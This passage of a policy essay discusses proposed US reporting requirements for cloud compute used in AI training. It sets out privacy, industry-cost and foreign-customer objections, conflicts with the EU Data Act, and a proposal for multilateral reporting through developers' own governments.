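The privacy objection is mainly that reporting requirements could expand. A government that starts by collecting accelerator-hours may find them too vague and ask what the customer was training, then ask to see the data. Lu acknowledges the pressure to ask for more, since the figures that raise the fewest privacy problems may not be the best indicators of danger.

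The best reply is that a regulator measuring demand needs much less information than one looking for dangerous models. A law could list the permitted figures, exclude content and set a threshold far above what any individual would use. Congress could still amend the law, but officials couldn't quietly expand its scope. This reply is more convincing for rented chips than for chatbots, whose providers already hold sensitive records about hundreds of millions of people.

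#### Industry

Cloud companies resisted customer checks well before the 2024 proposals. According to Allison and Triolo, an earlier attempt to require them stalled at the start of the Biden administration amid industry pushback. Lu discusses how malicious customers could evade checks, citing 2021 comments by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Besides using forged identities and shell companies, these customers might buy access to an account that had already passed.

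That is a serious argument against relying on such checks to catch criminals, but a weaker one against using them to measure demand, because false names distort measures of how concentrated demand is but don't change total demand.

The strength of the industry's complaint about cost depends on what information the government requires. Allison and Triolo point out that providers can see when a customer uses a lot of computing capacity, but would have to rely on the customer for much of what the 2024 draft would have required, including details of the customer's safety testing and past security breaches. Limiting reports to billing records would avoid most of the work of collecting that information. The data could still leak, which is probably the industry's best argument, and the government can answer it only by giving the data strong legal protection and keeping the database small.

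The comment period on the November 2026 rule is still open, so its critics have not finished making their case.

#### Foreign customers

Customers outside the United States have the least reason to trust the scheme. They would be giving sensitive business information to a foreign government that they can't vote out and that may favour their American rivals. The 2024 draft would also have let the US government order a cloud company to close a foreign customer's account. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance".

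A US reporting requirement could also clash with European law. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where access would conflict with European law. The US could then order an American company to report a French customer's use when European law requires the company to refuse.

Allison and Triolo propose that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its report. Mistral, for example, would report to France, and Washington would not routinely see the details of its training runs. US officials could also reply that the rules would affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models, but that is a weaker answer.

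This would work for measuring demand only if governments used the same units and reporting periods, and agreed on which government counts, for example, a French company's use of chips in Texas. Allison and Triolo expect that including China would be a significant challenge, though they think it would be more likely to join a multilateral scheme than one designed by the United States.
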